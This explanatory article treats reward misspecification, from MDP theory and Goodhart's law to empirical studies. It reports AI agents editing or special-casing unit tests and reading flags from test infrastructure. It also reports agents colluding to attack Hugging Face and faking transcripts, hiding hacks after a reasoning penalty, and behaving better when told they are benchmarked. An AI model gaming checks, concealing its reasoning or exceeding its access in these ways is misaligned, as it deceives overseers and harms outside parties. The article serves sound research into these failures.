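# Proxy objectives and reward misspecification in sequential decision problems

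## What is a proxy objective in a sequential decision problem?

In a sequential decision problem, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Chess programs, warehouse robots and chatbots in long conversations all face such problems. The designer usually writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent might do, instead of specifying what to do in every situation. An algorithm then searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to find such behaviour when the agent has to learn from experience.

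A proxy objective is a stand-in for the designer's real aim, such as average vehicle speed for good traffic flow. Sometimes the designer doesn't need one, because the real aim can be written down exactly. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives chess as the easy case, with a reward of 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for every other position. This reward leaves nothing out, since a player cares about keeping the queen only because it helps to win. Nobody knows how to write such a complete reward function for a self-driving car. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) lists arrival time, passenger comfort and traffic law among the things the function would have to measure and then weigh against each other. In practice, the designer of such a system settles for a proxy.

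The true reward, R, is the function that scores each state and action by how much the designer values it. The agent usually has no access to R, and the function it maximises instead is called the proxy reward, R̂.

### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function P(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a rule for choosing the starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

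In a small illustrative example, a robot looks after a room that is either dirty (state D) or clean (state C). In D, the robot can clean, which moves the room to C, or wait, which leaves it in D. In C, the robot can rest, which leaves the room in C, or spill something, which returns it to D. Each action always has the stated effect. The designer wants the room to become clean and stay clean, so the true reward is 1 for each step the robot rests in C and 0 otherwise.

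A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or its probabilities over actions. "Clean when dirty, rest when clean" is a policy. The robot has four policies that never randomise and infinitely many that do. The return of a policy is the expected sum of the rewards it earns, with each further step counting for a little less:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, the discount factor γ keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and gives early rewards more weight than late ones. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. The expected length of the interaction is then about 1/(1−γ) steps. This is the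 agent's effective horizon, which is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99. An agent with γ = 0 considers only its immediate reward.

### Values and the Bellman equation

The value function V(s) is the return from starting in state s and following a given policy. Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. V* is the value function under the best possible policy.

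Computing V* looks as if it should require a search over infinitely long plans. It doesn't, because of an observation that the mathematician Richard Bellman made in the 1950s. A long plan splits into a first step and a remainder, and if the whole plan is the best one available then the remainder must be the best one available from wherever the first step lands. So the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for whichever action makes that total largest:

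V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation. Only one value function satisfies it in every state, and a policy that always picks a maximising action is optimal.

With γ = 0.9, resting in C gives V(C) = 1 + 0.9·V(C), so V(C) = 10. Cleaning in D earns nothing now and leads to C, so V(D) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Spilling from C and waiting in D are each worth only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the robot's best policy is to rest in C and clean in D.

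In larger problems a computer solves the equation by value iteration. It starts from any guess at the values, puts the guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Vₖ(s′) ]

Each sweep multiplies the largest error over all states by γ or less. In the first three sweeps, the robot's value for C rises from 0 to 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and its error falls from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.29. After 44 sweeps the error is below 0.1. Problems where distant rewards matter more take more sweeps, because the error shrinks slowly when γ is close to 1.

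### Return as reward times occupancy

There is a second way to compute a return. Instead of following the agent through time and adding up rewards, one can count how often it does each thing and multiply by what each thing pays. The count is the occupancy measure:

μ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

At time t the expected reward is the sum of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)·R(s,a) over all states and actions. Weighting by γᵗ, adding over t and swapping the order of the two sums gives

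J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ μ(s,a) R(s,a)

In this form the entries of μ sum to 1/(1−γ), because the probabilities at each step sum to 1 and the weights γᵗ sum to 1/(1−γ). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses these unscaled counts. Laidlaw and colleagues multiply both the counts and the return by 1 − γ, so that the counts sum to 1 and the return becomes the average reward over the states and actions the policy visits. This scaling does not change how policies rank, but the same bound can differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ) from one paper to another.

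The formula separates the policy's effect on the return from the designer's, which the step-by-step sum mixes together. With the transitions fixed, the policy determines μ, the designer determines R, and the return is linear in each. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this to describe planning geometrically. The occupancies that policies can achieve (unscaled in that paper) fill a convex solid with flat faces, and each corner is the occupancy of a policy that never randomises. A reward function is a direction in that space, and the best policy is one whose occupancy lies as far as possible in the direction of R. Replacing R with R̂ changes the direction somewhat, so a different corner may be optimal.

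### Where a stand-in can enter

Someone has to supply the reward, the transition function and the next-state values on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each is usually a proxy for something better.

The planner's transition function, its model of how the world responds to actions, can also be wrong. The planner can then prefer a policy because of the error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats this as a close counterpart of exploiting a wrong reward.

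The value estimate gets less attention. Exact values are impractical to compute when a state combines many features, because each feature multiplies the number of states, so practical algorithms approximate V, often with a neural network. Suppose the robot has the true reward and a perfect model but estimates the dirty room's value at 12 when the correct value is 9. In C, whose value it correctly estimates at 10, it calculates a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for resting and 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 for spilling, so it spills.

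Value iteration can correct an error of this sort. It converges from any starting guess, so more sweeps will bring the 12 down to 9, provided the algorithm can store a separate number for each state. A neural network generally can't, and then convergence isn't guaranteed. More computation won't correct an error in the reward or the transition model, because value iteration then converges to the optimal values for the wrong problem.

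### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Informally, reward hacking is gaining proxy return in a way that leaves true return low. The formal definitions differ on what counts as low and which functions count as proxies. The worry is much older than the term. Van Roy traces it to King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold, and to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the purpose put into a machine had better be "the purpose which we really desire".

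Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 article on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". Most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exam marks, which normally track what a student knows. A student under enough pressure to score well may cheat, which raises their marks without adding to their knowledge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an office cleaning robot whose success might ordinarily be proportional to the bleach it uses. A designer therefore rewards it for using bleach, and the robot pours bleach down the drain.

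Goodhart's law, as a saying, doesn't specify how much optimization makes a measure unreliable, or which measures would remain reliable under that much optimization. To answer those questions, we need a problem small enough to solve.

### The robot that cleans and spills

Russell and Norvig (1995) warn in a footnote to their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, that if the designer measures success by the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. The designer should measure how clean the floor is, but that is harder than weighing dirt. The two-state room is enough to work out this example exactly.

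In the same example, still with γ = 0.9, suppose the proxy reward is 1 for each act of cleaning and 0 for anything else. In D the robot cleans, so V(D) = 1 + 0.9·V(C). In C, neither resting nor spilling earns any reward, but spilling returns the robot to D, where it can clean again, so V(C) = 0.9·V(D). Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(D) = 1 + 0.81·V(D), so V(D) = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26 and V(C) ≈ 4.74. Resting for one step in C before resuming the loop would reduce the value to 0.9 × 4.74 ≈ 4.26, so the proxy-optimal policy is to clean and spill forever. This policy never rests in a clean room, so its true return is 0, and its regret (the true return of the best policy minus its own) is 9 from a dirty start and 10 from a clean one.

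The occupancies show where the return goes. These start from D and are unscaled, so each row of counts sums to 10:

| Policy | Wait in D | Clean in D | Rest in C | Spill in C | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean once, then rest | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Clean and spill forever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 | 5.26 |

The proxy correctly ranks a robot that cleans once and rests above one that waits. A designer who had only watched robots that don't spill would find that cleaning correlates with true return. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually choose a proxy this way, by imagining a range of ordinary behaviour and picking something that tracks the aim within it. Optimisation then moves the agent outside that range.

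Two steps of lookahead are enough to make spilling look better than resting. If value iteration on the proxy starts from zero, the first sweep gives D a value of 1 and C a value of 0, and spilling looks no better than resting. On the second sweep, spilling is worth 0.9 and resting 0. Similarly, a soccer-playing agent in *Reinforcement Learning* that earns an artificial reward for contact with the ball might learn to touch and release it over and over instead of trying to win.

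### A penalty for spilling

The natural fix is to penalize the robot for spilling. *Agents* (2022), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, raises the possibility of a large penalty for dumping in the vacuum-cleaner version of the problem, since an agent that earns a point per cleaned square can repeatedly dump dirt and clean it up. We can use the two-state room to work out how large the penalty needs to be.

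Let the proxy pay 1 for cleaning and −c for spilling. A robot in C that rests forever gets 0. A robot that spills pays c now and earns 1 one step later, which is worth γ now, so the round trip is worth γ − c. The trip takes two steps and then starts again, each time with a further discount of γ²:

V(C) = (γ − c)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γ − c)/(1 − γ²)

The denominator is positive for every γ below 1. The loop therefore pays exactly when γ exceeds c.

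Suppose the penalty for spilling is c = 0.5. For a short-sighted robot with γ = 0.4, the loop has a value of −0.12, so the robot cleans the room once and rests, as the designer wanted. For a far-sighted robot with γ = 0.9, the loop has a value of 2.11, so the robot spills and cleans forever, and the true return is 0 again. The room and the proxy reward are the same in both cases. A designer who tested the penalty only on the short-sighted robot would see it work and have no reason to expect it to fail on the far-sighted one. A penalty of 1 or more removes the incentive to repeat the loop for every γ below 1, but it only addresses spilling, which the designer must anticipate in order to penalize.

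Karwowski and colleagues tested whether a longer horizon makes optimising a proxy more harmful in general. They randomly generated MDPs with 8 to 64 states and 2 to 16 actions, varied γ between 0 and 1, and measured how far the true return fell from its peak as they optimised a proxy harder. The fall was only slightly larger for far-sighted agents. Its correlation with γ was 0.07, and moving γ from one end of its range to the other added about 0.007 to the fall, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Random rewards may not contain many loops as neat as the robot's. Either way, the sharp threshold at γ = c is specific to the robot example.

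Short-sightedness can also cause bad behaviour, even under the true reward. If that reward also subtracts 1 for cleaning, to account for wear and electricity, then cleaning a dirty room and resting forever is worth −1 + γ/(1−γ), which is positive only when γ is above 0.5. The robot with γ = 0.4 would leave the room dirty forever, even though its reward at each step is exactly what the designer values.

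## Does optimising a proxy go wrong in trained agents?

The cleaning robot spills because value iteration finds the exact optimum of its proxy reward. A neural network trained by trial and error may never reach that optimum, because its capacity and experience are limited, and it may never discover the equivalent of spilling. To test whether optimising a proxy goes wrong in such agents, a researcher needs a second score that measures what the designer wants and plays no part in training. Simulators make this easy because the researcher can write both reward functions and train on only one.

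### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied agents trained on proxy rewards in four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, the agent controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic task, it tightens, loosens or keeps social distancing rules each day for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it doses insulin every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

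The study's nine proxies for these tasks each have one of three faults. A misweighted proxy contains the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures the quantity over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

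Pan and colleagues then trained networks of many sizes on each proxy, with the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, and scored the results on the true reward:

| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Kind of fault | Does true reward fall? | Is the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
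| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
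| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Rewards low health risk, not low cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine settings. In four of those, it fell abruptly at some network size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp, where the proxy is average speed. Small networks learned to merge their car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to keep the car parked on the ramp. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 highway cars travel at 30 metres per second, and that a merging car brings the speed of every car, including its own, to 25. If the car stays on the ramp instead, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, so the proxy is higher even though the parked car's passengers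 never get to work.

The pandemic and glucose results are less clear-cut because the "true" reward in each is open to dispute. When the proxy left out the unpopularity of restrictions, larger networks imposed them before hospitals filled up, and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the unpopularity of early restrictions. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the safer treatment cost more, and Pan and colleagues define the true reward as cost, from the point of view of a poorer patient. Many doctors would prefer the safer policy even though it scored worse. The three traffic failures don't depend on a disputed choice of true reward.

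The designer mostly couldn't have spotted the bad proxies by checking whether they correlate with the true reward. Over 30 trial runs per trained network, the two rewards were positively correlated in nearly every setting, including ones where hacking occurred. Average speed on the merging highway was the only proxy with a negative correlation. Comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one didn't reliably expose the failures either. Pan and colleagues tried three detectors that did this. On at least one task, each ranked a bad policy above an acceptable one more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

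Riverraid with the shooting penalty was one of the four harmless cases. The proxy rewarded staying alive while firing as little as possible (a "pacifist run"), and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and picked up points at checkpoints, so both rewards rose. A few agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. Harm was also the exception in the random decision problems of Karwowski and colleagues, where the true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

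"Harmless" here means harmless as networks grow. Network size is only one source of optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the agent maximises the proxy. Training time is another. The Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement was harmless as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell.

### A reward model as the truth

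That rise and fall is the Goodhart effect, and measuring its shape takes far more data than nine simulated settings provide. Language models are a natural setting for measuring it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to maximise the reward model's score. The true reward is what people would prefer, which is expensive to measure at hundreds of points along a curve.

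Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the answers.

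They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the starting language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the result had moved from the starting model, or base policy, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the new policy π, and π₀ is the base policy. The divergence is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as π favours answers that π₀ would rarely give. For small changes it grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, as the distance. With the gold score set to 0 for the base policy, these curves fitted their data:

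Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. In both formulas, αd is the gain from moving towards answers the proxy scores highly, and the term with β is a loss that eventually grows faster than the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β), and returns to the base policy's score at d = α/β, twice the distance to the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to the base policy's score at e ≈ 2.72 times that distance, so its decline after the peak is gentler. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which is why Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds close to the base policy.

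Best-of-n has a convenient formula for the divergence, log n − (n−1)/n, so one can see directly what extra samples buy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, the curve gives:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

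Choosing the best of 10 answers gets most of the available benefit, and even the best of 60,000 beats a single answer drawn at random. The whole gain would disappear at about 24 million samples. Optimising this proxy helps the designer until the benefit peaks, and stopping somewhat late loses little of the gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models gave higher gold scores and smaller losses, in a pattern regular enough to predict the height of the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons in the training data, the proxy did little better than chance. More data helped beyond that point, but they found no simple formula for the effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still lists this as a gap in the original work.

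Unlike the larger networks in the traffic simulations, a language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold score was nearly the same. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues compared the two models at equal distances from their base policies, whereas in the traffic task a larger network could learn behaviour that a smaller one never reached. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, however, so distance can't be used to compare optimisation pressure across the two methods.

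Two features of the set-up limit how far the curves generalise. First, each episode contains a single decision, with the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action. The discount factor and the transition function have no role, so the experiment can't show how a flawed reward affects behaviour over many steps. Second, the gold model is a neural network of the same family as the proxies, and its labels contain no noise, so human judges may disagree with a proxy in ways that the gold model doesn't.

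*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives some evidence that the shape also appears outside this set-up. Direct alignment methods train the language model on preference data without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score, the reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. However, the judge was still a model, and each prompt got only one answer.

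### Coding agents and their tests

By 2026, much of the concern about reward hacking had moved to agents that write software over many steps. Developers often train these agents with unit tests or other automatic checks, whose results look more objective than a reward model's scores. A unit test is a small program that runs the code and compares its output with an expected value. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such checks are narrow, because a checker gives the same score to every route that ends in the right output. For example, a test passes whether the agent fixes the bug or adds a line that prints the expected answer.

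On ordinary tasks, it is hard to tell how often agents take the second route, because someone has to read the code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests in two existing sets of coding problems so that no correct program can pass. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, for instance from 2 to 3. The "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The instructions tell the agent to put the written specification first and not to modify the tests. An agent can therefore pass only by breaking the specification, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

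On the tasks built from SWE-bench, which involve fixing bugs across several files of real software, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of one-off cases and 54% of conflicting ones. On LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, it cheated in 2.9% of one-off cases. Zhong and colleagues found four methods of cheating. Some agents edited the tests against instructions. Others recognised the test inputs and returned special answers for them, redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true, or counted how often the test called a function and changed the answer on the second call. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests (over 79% of their cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks), while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

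Small changes in the set-up moved these rates a great deal:

- On the conflicting puzzles, the strictest of four prompts, which told the agent to stop and explain any flawed test, cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. For o3 the strict prompt still left 33%.
- An option to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.
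- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Making the tests read-only kept the legitimate performance and stopped the editing, though not the special-casing.
- Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised average success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

ImpossibleBench measures cheating unambiguously, but only on tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly. Its results are weak evidence of how often agents cheat on tasks they could complete properly. It also tests models after training, so it shows that they tend to cheat but not which part of training caused this.

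*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 solvable programming projects, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agent can see tests that check each feature alone, while hidden tests check the same features in combination, as a user would need them. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones. The difference between the two pass rates was larger for smaller models, the opposite of the pattern in the traffic simulations. But an agent may fail the hidden tests either because it gamed the visible ones or because it tried to combine the features and wasn't capable enough, so smaller models may do worse simply because they make more mistakes.

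Reading agents' logs can show whether they earned a high score or cheated. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The proxy for breaking into a system was submitting a hidden string, the "flag". Under the ordinary prompt, the models submitted the correct flag in 41.5% of runs but earned it in only 26.1%. In the other runs with a correct flag, they had looked up published solutions or read the flag from the testing infrastructure. Prompts against cheating reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs, although four models cheated more when warned. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in five leading models on cyber tasks, and that most of the five would not admit it when asked.

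Newer models generally hack less often. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time on a set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when prompted not to. The corresponding rates for the earlier Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in which an agent could fool the scorer or cross a boundary to reach its goal. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

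However, a low cheating rate on a test might not carry over to ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Fable 5.2 was known to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. On peralice's wider set of tasks, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although the two tied in Gray Swan's test. Such rankings evidently depend a lot on which tasks are included.

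Some of the best-known evidence comes from incidents, which don't show how common the problem is. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that found a way to exchange messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. METR concluded from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many also looked for ways to fake their own transcripts because they mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. The incident shows that agents can pursue a score to the point of attacking an outside company, but we can't tell how much true return they gave up, because nobody was scoring them on a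 true reward.

### A legal model that stops answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did record both scores during training, on a proxy that they made bad on purpose. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions, and rewarded it only for looking like a lawyer:

R̂ = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

They measured each quantity in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped it at three. The proxy does not depend on the answer. The true reward, which they logged without training on it, was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

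After training, accuracy on 320 fresh questions had dropped from 50.0% to 7.2%. Nearly all of the drop came from missing answers: the share of responses with a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, but the higher figure is based on about 35 answers, and accuracy among answered questions fell on a smaller question set. Responses grew from 107 to 193 words and contained about ten times as many citations.

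Sahoo and Shenk describe this as a model that learned not to commit itself, and they offer a proof that abstaining is optimal when the proxy doesn't penalise it. The proof assumes that a response can be equally long and lawyerly with or without an answer. Under that assumption, however, the proxy scores answering and abstaining equally, and abstaining outscores only policies that sometimes give short answers. Many responses may also have been cut off before they reached the answer. The experiment limited responses to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the proxy rewarded length beyond that point and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. Responses averaged 250 tokens over the second half of training. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish the two explanations, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would do so.

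The size of the damage also depends on which true score one uses. Before training, the model was right on 50% of questions and wrong on 40%, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it was right on 7.2% and wrong on 3.7%, for an average of about 0.035. Accuracy fell by about 43 percentage points, but the signed true reward, which is right answers minus wrong ones, fell by only about 0.065. The model had been wrong almost as often as it was right, so it lost little reward by not answering. A client who wanted an answer would care more about the fall in accuracy, while one who feared bad advice might not mind the change.

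### A penalty on the written reasoning

An agent's final output may not reveal a shortcut, so developers also read the reasoning it writes before answering. This reasoning often includes an explicit plan to special-case a test. It is therefore a useful proxy for what the agent is doing, as long as training doesn't optimise the reasoning itself.

Optimising a proxy went wrong in one of Google's training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts dropped by 61%, and the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

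*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives more detail. The 61% refers to how often words associated with hacking appeared in the reasoning. Over the same run, solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the number of hacks, then silent hacks roughly quadrupled, since 1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 is about 4.1. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

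This was a small run that fed into no released model, and Google analysed it after the fact. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in such talk in the first run. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because ordinary reinforcement learning on a flawed reward can increase hacking without such a penalty.

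A model's written reasoning can also become misleading even when training does not penalise it for mentioning hacks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, openly available models learned to hack their coding tasks across a range of settings. When training penalised divergence from the base policy, the model still hacked, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

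## How do small errors grow when a planner maximises over them?

Many of the proxies in those experiments left out something obvious, such as whether a legal answer was correct. A proxy whose errors are small in every state does only a little harm. Usually, though, the designer knows only that the errors are small on average, and a planner that maximises the proxy tends to find the states where they are large.

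### Small errors everywhere

Suppose the proxy reward is never more than ε away from the true reward, for any state and action. A return is a sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, and unscaled occupancies add up to 1/(1−γ). Replacing one reward function with the other therefore changes the return of any policy by at most ε/(1−γ). Write J for true return, Ĵ for proxy return, π* for the policy that maximises J and π̂ for the policy that maximises Ĵ. The regret splits into three differences:

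J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle difference is zero or negative, because π̂ has the highest proxy return. The other two are at most ε/(1−γ) each, so

regret ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and true rewards between 0 and 1, the planner loses at most 2 out of a possible 100.

*Bounding Goodhart's Law*, an online post that makes this argument, points out that the proxy doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. The first difference is large only if the proxy underestimates rewards where π* goes, and the last only if it overestimates them where π̂ goes. An underestimate in a place that neither policy visits adds nothing to either difference, so a designer who knows little about some region should guess low. π* can also be replaced by any other policy the designer wants to compare against, such as a human's, and the sum then limits how much worse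 the planner can do than that policy.

A similar guarantee covers errors in the value estimates. Suppose the planner knows the true reward and the transition function, but its estimate V̂ is up to ε away from the optimal value V* in each state. It acts greedily, meaning that it picks the action with the highest sum of reward and discounted estimated value. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that from any state this policy loses at most

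2γε/(1−γ)

In the proof, L is the policy's largest loss from any state. At the state where that loss occurs, the value estimate may be ε too high for what follows the chosen action and ε too low for what follows the best action, so choosing the wrong action adds at most 2γε to the loss. From the next state onward, the policy loses at most L by definition, and this later loss is discounted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ). If the reward is also wrong by up to δ, the numerator becomes 2γε + 2δ. Errors in the transition function add a further loss.

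The two-state cleaning room shows that this bound can be exact, although the course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) suggest that it is probably loose. At γ = 0.9, the clean state is worth 10 and the dirty one 9. Suppose the robot estimates both at 9.5. In the dirty state, cleaning and waiting then look equally good, at 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55 each. If the robot breaks the tie by waiting, it waits forever and loses 9, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.9 × 0.5/0.1 = 9. With any smaller error, the robot would have cleaned and lost nothing. The loss can therefore stay at zero until the error is large enough to reverse a choice, then jump because the planner repeats the wrong choice at every step.

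The value bound has two practical limitations. The planner can't measure ε without knowing V*. As Singh and Yee note, it can instead measure how much one more sweep of value iteration would change its estimates. If the largest change is c, then ε is at most c/(1−γ), but substituting this into the bound adds a second factor of 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a change of 0.01 guarantees only that the loss is below 198, when the best possible return is 100. A policy with a small loss can also fail completely. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, then at γ = 0.9 the goal is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches it loses only about 0.005.

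### Small errors on average

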